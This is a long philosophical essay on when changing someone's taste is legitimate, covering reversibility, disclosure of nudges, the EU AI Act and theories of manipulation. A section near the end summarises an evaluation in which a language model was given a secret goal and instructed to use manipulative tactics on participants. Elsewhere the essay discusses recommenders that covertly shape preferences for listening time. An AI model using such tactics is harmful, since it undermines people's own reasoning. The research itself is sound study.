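In a reply to Ammann, one reader argued that some good changes leave no room for course-correction, and compared them to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping in the middle risks injury. The reader would call such a change illegitimate, because the person couldn't correct it along the way, but still acceptable if the person wants it now and would still want it if they knew more and had thought harder.

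The objection applies to ordinary ways of acquiring a taste. The listener in the example based on Stigler and Becker's model has to get through two dull months before she enjoys music more than television. If she can quit at any time and judges by how much she is enjoying herself, she will quit. She might do better to pay for a term of lessons in advance, or make a promise to a friend that would be embarrassing to break.

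Ammann agrees that this point has merit, and that people can sometimes be better off if they can commit themselves for a while. But she is wary of appealing to what a better-informed version of the person would want. There may be several such versions who disagree, and in practice nobody knows what any of them would accept. She also concedes that insisting on legitimacy rules out some good outcomes. For example, it would rule out pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. She thinks these losses are justified because abandoning legitimacy risks much worse outcomes.

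Her answer is convincing when someone other than the listener wants to press the button, because a system that converted people could excuse almost anything by appealing to what their wiser selves would say. Her answer is less convincing when the listener commits herself to a term, knowing roughly what it will involve and when it will end. The listener directs the change by choosing the commitment, even if she gives up the chance to redirect it each week. When the term ends, she can decide whether to continue.

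Sometimes people need a commitment to protect them from gradual change. Gandhi's best defence against the pills might be to sign a binding agreement, before he takes the first, to take no more than three. After the third he might want to break it, and could complain that his earlier self had trapped him. Alice wanted the same kind of protection when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food. A rule that people must always be free to change course would forbid both arrangements, even though both are meant to preserve someone's judgement.

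### Insurance against a mistake

Reversibility is easier to defend as insurance against a bad change than as a sign that the change was legitimate. As an invented example, suppose 100 people let a music service introduce them to something new. Judged by their original tastes, 25 of them gain something worth 100 points each, and the other 75 acquire a habit that leaves each of them 40 points worse off.

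| What happens to the 75 | Total for the 100 people |
|---|---|
| They can't get rid of the habit | 2,500 − 3,000 = −500 |
| All of them drop it, at a cost of 4 points each | 2,500 − 300 = 2,200 |
| All could drop it, but only 25 see a reason to | 2,500 − 100 − 2,000 = 400 |
| All could drop it, but none see a reason to | 2,500 − 3,000 = −500 |

Being able to undo a change in taste makes an otherwise bad risk worth taking, provided people use that ability. If the new habit stops them from seeing anything wrong, they are no better off than if the change were permanent. The protection therefore depends on the third kind of reversibility, the ability to judge the new taste critically, or on someone else who can give the person a chance to look at it from outside.

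Pugh describes a medical example of the latter. A man with Parkinson's disease received brain stimulation that eased his movement problems but made him manic and unable to make competent decisions. With the stimulation off, he could think clearly but was severely disabled. His doctors therefore asked him to decide while it was off, and he chose to have it switched back on, although this meant living on a psychiatric ward instead of in a nursing home.

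He had experienced both conditions, so he was better informed than the would-be vampire, who can't try the new life and then come back. In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D’Sa (2025) propose deliberately using the reversibility of brain stimulation to obtain treatment preferences that are more authentically the patient's own. Something similar could work for taste. A music service could suspend its recommendations for a month and then ask listeners whether they wanted them back.

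Such a break doesn't make someone a fully neutral judge. The Parkinson's patient had to decide while severely disabled, which might have made mania look more attractive. A listener in the first week without her usual music may simply miss it, as a smoker misses cigarettes. After a month she may have a better idea of what the music adds to her life, but if her changed tastes last as long as those of the X users seem to, she will still be judging by them.

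Being able to undo a change also doesn't excuse the person who causes the harm. A thief who returns a car undamaged has still stolen it, and Elsa's cult would have wronged her even if the drugs wore off over a weekend. But when a change could be permanent, there is good reason to demand more evidence that it will be worth having and to take more care about who brings it about. A school can teach children to read without offering a way to undo it because generations of readers have shown what literacy does for people. Nobody has comparable evidence about the effects of an assistant choosing someone's music every day for five years.

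## Does it matter whether the influence is disclosed?

People can't decide to undo an influence they have never noticed. Finley could have deleted the video app any evening, but had little reason to consider it without knowing that the app was shaping Finley's tastes. The transparency test therefore rules out changes in taste caused by hidden influence.

### Is manipulation always hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They think covertness separates manipulation from both argument and force. Someone held at gunpoint or listening to a sales pitch knows what is going on, and can treat the other person's wishes as one more fact to consider. Someone who doesn't know they are being influenced can't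 do that, and carries out another person's plan believing it to be their own.

They defend this with two cases about a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one, his friends put the finest martinis in front of him and he gives in. In the other, his friends know he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he stays sober. On their view, only the friends who posted the articles manipulated him, although he agrees he was better off not drinking.

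The usual objection is that some manipulation is done openly. A mother who sighs that she'll just spend Christmas alone, for example, is hiding nothing from her son. Susser and his co-authors reply that if the son can't resist, she has coerced him, and if he can, he has merely given in to a bad reason. The answer is neat, but "coerced" is a strange word for pressuring someone with a sigh.

Ashton and Franklin side instead with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who deny that manipulation has to be hidden. Benn and Lazar count influence as manipulative if it undermines someone's ability to choose in line with their own goals, for instance by exploiting a bias or a passing mood. Casinos do this covertly by not hanging clocks. But many human weaknesses are just as strong when we know about them, so a gambler who has read about slot machines may still be unable to stop playing.

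The two sides disagree less about Elsa than one might expect. If her cult explained on the first evening what the drugs were for, Susser and his co-authors could still condemn it for coercing her. They would have more trouble with a friend who puts jazz on whenever Daniel visits, hoping it will grow on him. The friend's plan is covert, so it seems to count as manipulation, yet most people would forgive it. Parents also can't explain to a two-year-old why they keep serving carrots. Hiding an influence is at most a reason for suspicion, and disclosing it doesn't always make it harmless.

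### What there is to disclose

An influencer can disclose four things: that the influence is happening, how it works, what it is for, and who profits from it.

| | An open critic | A reviewer who hides a payment | A music recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it is happening | Obvious to any reader | Obvious to any reader | Listeners know that it picks songs, but may not think of it as changing their taste |
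| How it works | Mostly visible, since readers can check the remarks against the work | Visible, apart from any faults left out | Seldom explained in detail, and the company may not fully know |
| What it is for | Getting readers to hear what the critic hears | Hidden | Often described as finding songs people will like, though the score may be hours of listening |
| Who profits | The critic and the newspaper, whatever the verdict | Hidden | The company, though listeners may not know whether anyone paid to promote a song |

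A secretly paid reviewer puts every argument on the page and hides only the payment and the purpose of the review, but most readers would feel cheated on learning of them. As a rule of thumb, Benn and Lazar suggest distrusting persuasion that hides a fact that would weaken it. For example, a woman might trust a music service less if she learned that it had sold her an album as rebellious and sold the same album to her brother as traditional.

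A recommender's purpose is harder to identify because no person chose each song with a purpose in mind. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, avoid this problem by adopting a definition under which a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. It has such an incentive if changing the person increases its reward in training. A company could then disclose the purpose by publishing what the system is rewarded for in training. Telling a listener "We chose this because you like Radiohead" would not be enough if the system had learned to choose songs that delay the listener's bedtime.

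Ashton and Franklin would go further and have the recommender warn people beforehand. If it could predict how a recommendation would change someone's preferences, it could request permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users its estimate of what they like, such as 1970s musicals, and let them say that this was a passing mood. Both ideas depend on predicting changes in taste, and those predictions may be poor.

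### Do nudges work best in the dark?

In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark". If he was right, disclosing a nudge would weaken its effect. Researchers have mostly tested this with defaults, where a form has one option already selected. Some participants also see a message that points out the preselection or explains its purpose, and the researchers compare how many people in each group keep the preselected option.

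Michaelsen's *Transparency and nudging* (2024) reviewed these experiments. Among those that used defaults in choices with real consequences, only one found that disclosure weakened the nudge. In that study, the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%. Most of the others found no clear difference, and in a few, disclosure made people more likely to follow the nudge.

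*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications, covering 15,855 people. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.23). If half of people would accept a hidden default, roughly 55% would accept a disclosed one. But the advantage disappeared among studies that included a group with no nudge, and some of the messages had openly asked people to help the researchers. Two corrections for unpublished results put the effect near zero, while another raised it to 0.40. It is safer to conclude only that the pooled evidence doesn't show disclosure weakening these nudges.

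Part of the reason may be that people don't take in the disclosure. Michaelsen reports that in several studies, only about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer simple questions about it. Others notice the nudge without being told, as 71% of students did with a default in one experiment. In another pair of studies, about a third of people noticed the preselected option on their own, and almost 60% noticed it when a message mentioned it.

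This affects how we read a null result. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a default raises acceptance by 20 points among people who don't notice it and has no effect on those who do. If a third of the undisclosed group notice it, acceptance in that group rises by about 13 points. If 60% of the disclosed group notice it, acceptance there rises by 8. The groups would differ by only about 5 points, even though noticing the default removes its effect entirely. An experiment with 850 people split between two groups could easily miss that difference.

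The evidence also bears only indirectly on taste. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects. The closest studies are two Dutch field experiments on food, with 589 and 1,090 people, where disclosure made almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations). They measured what people chose, and someone can keep choosing a food because it is within easy reach without coming to like it.

Labels on AI writing have given a similar result. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly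 change this effect, though 92% of the people who saw a label believed it.

It may be quite reasonable to be persuaded by an argument you know came from a computer, since a good argument for paying athletes is no worse for its source. Companion chatbots may be different. Klenk (2025) points out in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that people tend to respond to such systems as if a person were speaking, even when they don't believe one is. Someone might read "you are talking to an AI" at the top of the screen every night and still feel comforted as if by a friend.

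### If the influence works anyway

An influencer that loses nothing by disclosing its influence has no good excuse for secrecy, and may even gain from being open. Michaelsen cites studies in which people thought worse of the designer of a choice when they learned about the nudge afterwards. Other studies found that telling people in advance did not damage the designer's reputation.

If an influence still works after it is disclosed, whether it is legitimate depends on why it works. People may know about it and not mind, as with a default donation to a charity they like. Or they may object to it but be unable to resist it, which is the possibility that worries Benn and Lazar. The average effect is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to find the people who understood the disclosure and objected to the influence, and check whether it affected them too.

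People may well be unable to use a disclosure to resist an influence on their taste. A person deciding whether to donate can use what she knows when she ticks the box, but a liking often builds up over many exposures, without any such moment of decision. People learned to prefer a drink that contained the stimulants in chocolate, and a list of ingredients probably wouldn't have stopped them. Cola cans are labelled as containing caffeine, and people still love cola. With taste, disclosure protects people mainly by letting them avoid the exposure, so it has to come early, and they need an alternative.

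A disclosure can also influence people itself. Michaelsen describes an experiment in which a message about a default had a larger effect alone than the default did, and the two together had the largest effect. If a recommender wrote its own explanations and was rewarded when people kept listening, the reward would favor explanations that themselves kept people listening, and "Because you have an unusually good ear" might be one of them.

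### The picture you thought a person had made

Knowing who made something affects how much people enjoy it. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which labelling an artwork as AI-made reduced people's enjoyment of it and changed how they perceived its colour and brightness. In a poetry experiment that Chen reanalysed, people who were told that a set of poems was by named poets rated the poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who were told that an AI program had written them.

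Outside the laboratory, pictures often come without labels, and viewers have to guess whether a person or an AI made them. Chen examined how those guesses relate to liking, using the public test of 50 human and AI pictures. Of the 11,123 people who took it, 9,152 both named a favourite and judged who made it. They thought their favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people thought so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how readily each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone. The link was about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones, and it appeared for all 50 pictures.

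People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person painted it, or they may think a person painted it because they enjoy it. They may also see an intention in the picture that leads them both to enjoy it and to think a person painted it. The test can't show which explanation is right, because people named their favourite after guessing and nobody varied what they believed about the source. The participants were also all readers of one blog, and the pictures were chosen to be hard to identify. In the poetry experiment, 230 people rated each poem before guessing its source, and each extra point of quality raised the chance of a "human" guess by 11.5 percentage points. Perceived quality was a poor guide to the source, since the AI poems got higher ratings on average (5.30 against 4.18).

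About 38% of those who named and judged a favourite had chosen an AI picture that they believed was human-made. Some of them would probably like it less if they found out. Chen cites an experiment in which people lowered their ratings of an image after learning that an AI had made it.

The original liking is suspect if people liked the picture partly as a record of what somebody had seen or felt, because then they were wrong about what they were looking at. But the later judgement isn't automatically better. If a label can make the same colours look different, it may be spoiling people's view of the picture rather than correcting it. Hume wanted a good judge to set aside friendship and enmity towards an author, and many viewers now feel some enmity towards this one. A liking that collapses when people learn the source must have depended on what they believed about the source, but whether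 that belief was relevant is a separate question.

The same goes for learning where one's own taste came from. Suppose a listener discovers that a record company paid for the playlists on which she came to love a singer. If she kept listening because the playlists seemed to show that everyone admired him, the discovery removes a false belief that supported her taste, and she has good reason to reconsider it. If she just becomes too angry to enjoy him, the songs are no worse than they were, and she could listen again in six months to see if she still likes them. If her taste survives the discovery, that doesn't prove much either, since Elsa might still love jazz after reading the cult's manual.

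### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats manipulation and labelling separately. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI outright, including some manipulation. An AI system falls under the ban on manipulation only if it meets three conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques that people aren't conscious of, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
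- Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can't escape the ban just by showing that it didn't mean to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, lawful persuasion falls outside the ban, and openness about what a system is doing is one sign that persuasion is lawful.

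The harm threshold excludes most changes in taste. Even if Finley's recommender used manipulative techniques, a passion for jazz is not a significant harm. Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories might be one, depending on what he did next.

The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 also dealt only with distorted behaviour. Commenting on that draft, Franklin and colleagues proposed that the Act should expressly prohibit systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort people's preferences. They worried mainly that a system might change what someone wants now and so change their behaviour in harmful ways much later, when it would be hard to identify the decision it had distorted. They also noted that systems that learn people's preferences in order to serve them tend to change those preferences in the process.

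Franklin and colleagues' proposal would clearly bring taste within the law, but regulators would have to decide which changes count as distortions. An app that teaches people to enjoy string quartets changes their preferences purposefully and materially. The proposal could exempt the app if it is open about what it does, since Franklin and colleagues treat covertness as a good sign of manipulation. They concede that this sign can mislead, because guilt trips are manipulative but not covert.

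The final Act did not adopt the change. Its ban, in force since February 2025, still refers to behaviour, so a change in someone's preferences matters only through the decisions it leads to. The Act also requires organisations that use AI-generated content to label it, as Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* explains. Listeners can learn from such a label that AI made a song, but not how the song is meant to affect them or who gains if it does. A service that slowly gave millions of people a harmless taste for its own generated music would probably break neither rule if it labelled the songs.

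## Must the change go through the person's reasoning?

Full disclosure wouldn't excuse Elsa's cult, because its drugs would still make her love jazz without her hearing anything new in the music or thinking anything over. For that reason alone, the cult fails the last of the four tests, the engagement of reason.

### Too little thought, or a mistake

Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Without the word "sufficiently", he would have to condemn a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice, or a graphic campaign against texting while driving. He thinks manipulation comes in degrees. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, a deer warning sign clearly is not, and a vivid sales pitch for a mortgage falls somewhere in between.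 In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he says instead that manipulation fails to respect this capacity, which leaves just as much to judgement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why it is hard to define manipulation more exactly in terms of reason. If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, as people imagine hypnosis does, guilt trips and nagging don't count, because their victims think about them a lot. But dressing up for a date counts as manipulation if every non-rational influence does. One could treat suitable emotions as part of reason, but we would then need to know which emotional appeals are suitable, which is close to the original question.

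On the philosopher Robert Noggle's rival account, manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a false belief, attention that dwells on something of little importance to the choice at hand, or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in all these ways, although Othello reasons intensely throughout. In his 2025 book, Noggle extends the idea to pressure, arguing that someone who gives in to nagging makes a mistake by acting against their own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether all manipulative pressure works like this.

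### Laugh tracks, background music and critics

A laugh track gives viewers nothing to think about, so by Sunstein's definition it looks manipulative. But viewers don't deliberate over a joke without a laugh track either. Sunstein acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote, where he says that some judgements, such as an immediate attraction to a food, are properly automatic, and that a friend might change them with associations or vivid pictures instead of arguments. He allows that this might be manipulation too but doesn't pursue the question. He also says that lifting people's mood isn't manipulation unless the aim is to influence their choices. A laugh track would then be suspect if a network added it to stop people changing channel, but harmless if it only made the evening jollier.

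To apply Noggle's account, we have to identify the viewers' mistake. Some may wrongly believe that a real audience laughed at the line. If they know the laughter is canned and it amuses them anyway, the only possible mistake is being amused by a joke that doesn't deserve it. The same laugh track would then be manipulative after a weak joke but harmless after a good one, where it might even help viewers notice something they had missed. This seems about right, but to apply it we need to know which jokes are good and, as with the deadpan comic, whether these viewers can still judge them.

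Sunstein's example of background music is a political advertisement that sets ugly photographs of an opponent to frightening music. The fear has nothing to do with the opponent's record, so Noggle could call the fear a mistake. A film composer uses the same technique on people who came to the film to be frightened, and the encyclopedia treats playing on emotions in drama as a case where manipulation may not be wrong.

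Suppose a video app plays one singer's songs under clips of a woman's friends on their summer holiday, until she gets a warm feeling whenever she hears him. The change in her taste did not go through her reasoning. But on Noggle's account, whether the app manipulated her depends largely on how she explains the feeling. She is mistaken if she thinks it comes from the singing, but if she knows that the songs remind her of summer, it is hard to say what mistake she has made.

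A critic such as Clark, who directs readers to the woman on the path in Poussin's landscape, does well on both accounts because readers can look at the picture and disagree, however eloquent he is. But in Noggle's original 1996 version, manipulation depended on whether the influencer was trying to make people fall short of what he saw as the proper standards. A critic who praises a novel he privately finds dull is then manipulating his readers, while a sincere colleague could print the same paragraph without manipulating anyone. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, hold that the influence must lead people into a real mistake, whatever the influencer thinks. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects the view of manipulation as trickery altogether, though it grants that this view handles many standard cases.

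A theory based on the influencer's own standards can't be applied to a recommender, which has no private opinion of the novel. Sunstein limits manipulation to intentional influence, which might exclude the recommender, though perhaps not the company. Michael Klenk's proposal, which the encyclopedia also describes, fits better. On his view, manipulators are careless in that they use a method without regard to whether it reveals any reason for the other person to think, feel or act as they wish. Klenk is describing a state of mind, but a system rewarded for hours of listening has the same indifference built in. It receives the same reward for a fine melody as for a well-timed reminder of summer if they add the same number of minutes.

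### Hardly anyone is argued into a taste

People seldom acquire a taste by argument, which is the main problem with requiring that the change go through their reasoning. Children get used to songs much as they get used to vegetables. Nursery teachers sing the same songs every morning and praise the children who join in. None of this appeals to the children's reasoning, so a strict rule would condemn nearly all of it.

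Adults aren't so different. Daniel's friend could give him reasons to go to a jazz concert, but those aren't reasons to enjoy it. Gorodeisky and Marcus (2018) make this distinction in *Aesthetic Rationality* using films. If seeing a film would improve your taste, you have a good reason to buy a ticket, but you still don't know what is good about the film. They compare this to being offered many new truths in exchange for believing something absurd. The offer might be worth accepting, but it wouldn't be evidence for the absurd belief. So arguments could persuade Daniel to keep going to concerts for weeks, but he would still have to come to like jazz by listening to it.

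Letting "sufficiently" vary with the person doesn't easily rescue Sunstein's definition. A parent perhaps needn't engage much reflection in a toddler, who can't reflect much. But a company advertising sweets would then also owe toddlers less than it owes their parents, and most people think it owes them more.

### Feelings that fit

Gorodeisky and Marcus offer a better solution, because they deny that reason works only through argument. They think that judging a film excellent, in the aesthetic sense, is the same as appreciating it, and that appreciation is a feeling that responds to the film's merits and presents the film as deserving it. Their example is *North by Northwest*. If someone says it is excellent and we ask why, they can point to the direction and the acting, which explain why they like the film and also show that it merits being liked. Citing a well-known critic wouldn't answer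 the question. The critic's opinion might be good evidence that the film is excellent, but we wanted to know what the speaker likes about it. Saying that Cary Grant resembles a favourite teacher wouldn't answer it either, because that explains the liking without showing that the film merits it.

On this view, a change in taste goes through reason if the new liking responds to what is worth liking in the work, even if nobody states an argument. Daniel's change qualifies if he enjoys a solo because of how it develops. The woman who likes the singer because of her friends' holidays doesn't meet this standard, though Gorodeisky and Marcus needn't think her pleasure is a bad thing. They describe someone who enjoys sleet in the face because it recalls happy days in Pittsburgh, but who doesn't suppose that everyone else ought to enjoy it.

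They also defend two principles that bear on the laugh track. The first is that other people's disagreement can be a good reason to doubt one's own aesthetic judgement, and the second is that it can't be an adequate basis for adopting theirs. If a roomful of people laugh at a comedian who doesn't amuse me, I have reason to wonder what I missed and perhaps to watch again, but I don't yet have any reason to find him funny. Recorded laughter that merely gets viewers to go along with it therefore doesn't give them an adequate basis for judging the joke funny, even when the joke is good.

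Skilful flattery makes the test harder to apply. Suppose a wine merchant tells a customer that few people have a palate like hers, and that those who do love this Burgundy. If she then loves it because loving it makes her feel discerning, her liking has the same defect as the fondness for Cary Grant. A more skilful merchant would say, "You noticed the cherry, didn't you? Hardly anyone does." Now she pays attention to the wine, which may really taste of cherry. Her pleasure is partly a response to the wine and partly a response to the compliment, and she may be unable to separate them, because a feeling can seem deserved to the person who has it even when it isn't.

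Early schooling raises the opposite problem. A four-year-old who loves a song because the teacher beams at her isn't yet responding to its merits, so her taste doesn't begin in reason, even if we count fitting feeling as part of reason. That wider definition may cover her later taste, if in a year or two she likes the song for its tune. Gorodeisky and Marcus could say that the teacher has good practical reasons to start this way, but then something other than the child's reason justifies the first year.

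### The man with the audio guide

A person can also respond to the right features and still depend too much on someone else. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, Nguyen imagines a museum visitor named Brandon who always rents the audio tour. He looks where it directs him and accepts its verdict only after he has seen the relevant qualities for himself. But he never looks for anything else, and he forms no view of his own when there is no guide. He seems to pass the test of fitting feeling, since the bold line he admires in Van Gogh's *Irises* is there and he sees it.

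Nguyen thinks Brandon's life is missing something important. His Autonomy Principle says that people should reach their aesthetic judgements by using their own abilities, which includes deciding what to look at and trying out interpretations. He separates this from the demand that people experience a work for themselves, which Brandon meets. Kate, a filmgoer, fails that demand when she assumes from her dislike of similar films that *Justice League* is boring and says so without having seen it. She shouldn't say so, but her aesthetic life is otherwise going well, since she thinks hard about every film she does see.

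It is less obvious why Brandon should look for himself when the guide is more reliable than he is. Hardly anyone objects to taking a doctor's word about pills. Nguyen answers that appreciating art is something like playing a game. Players try to win, but often they do so for the sake of playing, and someone who looks up the answer to a puzzle misses the fun. Likewise, people who appreciate art try to judge it correctly for the sake of the exploring this involves. In *Art as a Shelter from Science*, Nguyen (2023) describes avoiding expert testimony as a social norm that people have adopted, though they could have used the testimony.

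Brandon could reply that he doesn't want to play and would just like a pleasant afternoon with some good pictures. That reply seems unanswerable for one afternoon, but it is weaker for a whole life, particularly if he calls himself an art lover, as Nguyen's Brandon does.

Nguyen doesn't object to audio tours as a starting point, but it troubles him that Brandon never gets beyond them. An AI guide that was always available and commented helpfully on every picture could keep him at that stage without telling him anything false. The guide might avoid this simply by sometimes asking him what he sees before it comments.

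### Stronger afterwards

If the problem with Brandon is what he can't do alone, perhaps we should judge an influence by the abilities it leaves people with. A change in taste would pass this test if the person ended up better able to notice, compare and criticise, even if the influence made no use of those abilities. The person must also be able to criticise the new taste and whoever encouraged it, because otherwise a cult could pass the test just by training its members to hear music more accurately.

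Early schooling does much better here. Children who learned songs through copying and praise can later hear a wrong note, prefer one song to another and call the teacher's favourite sentimental. These methods helped them learn to reason about music, even though the methods never appealed to their reason. Some schooling still fails. Pupils who get good marks for admiring the approved poets and bad marks for finding them dull may learn to profess admiration and stop noticing what they feel.

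Flattery usually fails the test of stronger abilities too. A customer who hears that her palate is infallible has less reason to check it, and she may come to need the merchant to tell her what she has noticed. But flattery can also help someone develop the ability that was falsely praised. For example, a teacher tells a boy with an ordinary musical ear that he has a wonderful one, and he is so pleased that he practises for six years and develops a very good ear. On Noggle's account, the teacher manipulated him by giving him a false belief, but the change in his taste still passes the test of stronger abilities.

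Both verdicts can stand, because the boy's taste can be worth trusting even though the teacher lied to him. The encyclopedia has a similar case, in which a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that improves her skills of critical self-reflection. If the teacher could have got her there honestly, that would surely have been better, even if, as a defender might say, the manipulation did her no wrong. Judging an influence by its results leaves out whether the teacher was honest.

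The test is also too strict in small matters. A toddler who comes to like carrots may gain no critical ability, and nobody objects. So stronger abilities can't be necessary for every legitimate change, and the boy's case suggests they aren't always enough. They are most useful as evidence in long relationships, where a teacher has had years to influence a person's taste and can't point to arguments the person accepted. If the person still can't do anything without the teacher after those years, the teacher should have to explain why.

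### Counting manipulative cues

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which tries to measure the difference between persuasion and manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define rational persuasion as influence with an open goal that offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They count manipulation as a harm in itself, even if it changes nobody's mind.

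The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investment and health. Participants marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The rest discussed the subject for at least five exchanges with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a secret goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy. They had also told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these people and not to deceive the other half. Afterwards all participants marked their position again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

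One measure was the share of the model's replies that contained any of eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- disparaging outsiders or opponents
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second language model counted the cues, but only in the policy conversations, where the researchers had checked it against human ratings. It found cues in 30.3% of replies when the first model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't. If cues occurred independently in each reply, about 37% of people would meet at least one over five replies at the lower rate, compared with about 84% at the higher rate.

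The other measure was how many people strengthened their view, changed sides or took action.

| | The model compared with the cards | Effect of telling the model to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions moved more people, on three of four measures | No significant difference |
| Investment | Both versions moved more people, on three of four measures | More people strengthened their view; otherwise no significant difference |
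| Health | Without the instruction, fewer people strengthened their view than with the cards | More people changed sides |

In the policy conversations, more than tripling the rate of manipulative replies did not detectably change how many people shifted their position. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the person agreeing, while those in which it disparaged opponents or raised doubts about the person's surroundings were more likely to. These are only correlations, not corrected for the number tested, and a model may well use guilt when a conversation is already going badly. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

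Akbulut and colleagues call their second measure persuasive efficacy because it doesn't distinguish persuasion from manipulation. A person's move from 40 to 70 counts the same whether it came from a good argument or from fear.

### Would the measures work for taste?

The 0-to-100 scale would work as well for string quartets as for policies. The health experiments also measured a preference, since people rated which of two invented supplements they would rather have. But they had tried neither supplement and were choosing from descriptions of how fast each one worked and its side effects. On a real product, such descriptions could be true or false. The researchers would have to play a quartet to find out whether someone likes it.

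Some of the eight cues apply easily to musical taste. "Everyone with a good ear loves this" is pressure to conform, and "this recording disappears tonight" is false urgency if the recording will still be there tomorrow. But making people doubt their own perception is also part of honest music teaching. Teachers do it routinely when they say things like "Listen again, you missed the viola." To distinguish this from manipulation, anyone counting the cues would have to know whether the music included a viola.

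Flattery isn't among the eight cues, although the summary of Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) lists it as an ordinary example of manipulation. The wine merchant could therefore flatter a customer and still score zero. The app that plays a singer's music under holiday videos could also score zero, because the researchers measured only text.

Even if there is no fact about taste to be misled about, a guide can still mislead a listener about the facts around a work, such as who played it, how many people bought it and whether the viola enters in the twelfth bar. Researchers could count false statements about these. They couldn't check "This is deeply moving" in the same way, since the remark may be false when the guide makes it and true of the listener a month later, partly because the guide kept repeating it.

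An experiment on taste could keep most of the DeepMind design. Everyone would hear the same quartets over several weeks. One group's guide would point out what the instruments were doing, while the other group's guide would praise the listeners' ear and mention how many people loved the music. Neither guide would say anything false. If both groups came to like the quartets equally, their ratings wouldn't show which group had learned to listen. The researchers would have to play both groups a quartet that neither guide had mentioned and find out what each group could hear in it.

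## How can a trained taste be told from a conditioned one?

A trained taste comes with a gain in perception, so one way to tell it from a conditioned preference is to play listeners an unfamiliar quartet. Most real tastes mix both. A woman may hear far more in jazz than she used to and also love it because of the people she first heard it with.

Six signs might show how much of a change in taste is training:

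- Finer discrimination: the person can tell apart things that once seemed the same.
- Transfer: the gain extends to works the person has never met.
- Selectivity: repeated exposure does more for good works than for bad ones.
- Consistency: the person gives the same thing the same verdict on meeting it again unawares.
- Resistance to irrelevant cues: the verdict doesn't move with the price or the applause.
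- Matching reasons: the features the person mentions are really in the work, and really affect the verdict.

### One glass in three

To test whether people can tell two wines apart, an experimenter can pour three glasses, two of them from the same bottle, and ask which is the odd one out. Guessing alone would be right 33% of the time. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes two such tests by Roman Weil. Tasters were right 41% of the time when comparing a vintage that the critic Robert Parker rated highly with one he rated poorly, and 40% of the time when comparing a producer's regular and reserve bottlings. The better wine cost roughly ten times as much in both tests.

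If a share p of tasters can really tell the wines apart and the rest guess, the share who answer correctly is

c = p + (1 − p)/3, so p = (3c − 1)/2

With c at 0.41, p is about 0.12. Of every 100 tasters, about 12 could tell the vintages apart and another 29 guessed correctly. Weil also found that people who picked the right glass were about as likely to prefer the poor vintage as the good one. Most of them had guessed, though, so their preferences are weak evidence about the 12.

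Training seems to help, though perhaps not by making the nose more sensitive. In 2002, Wendy Parr and two colleagues found that wine experts were no better than novices at detecting a faint odour or naming smells, but were better at recognising smells they had met earlier in the session.

A test of discrimination has the advantage that each question has a right answer, just as the key in Hume's wine cask showed that the tasters were right. But it measures only what a person can perceive. A piano tuner may hear every flaw in a performance and not care for music, and Elsa might hear more in a solo than she used to while her love of the music comes entirely from the drugs. A poor score can also mislead if the test covers the wrong skill. Daniel may have learned to follow how a soloist develops a tune and still be unable to tell one brand of saxophone from another.

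### Two seconds of Monet before the lecture

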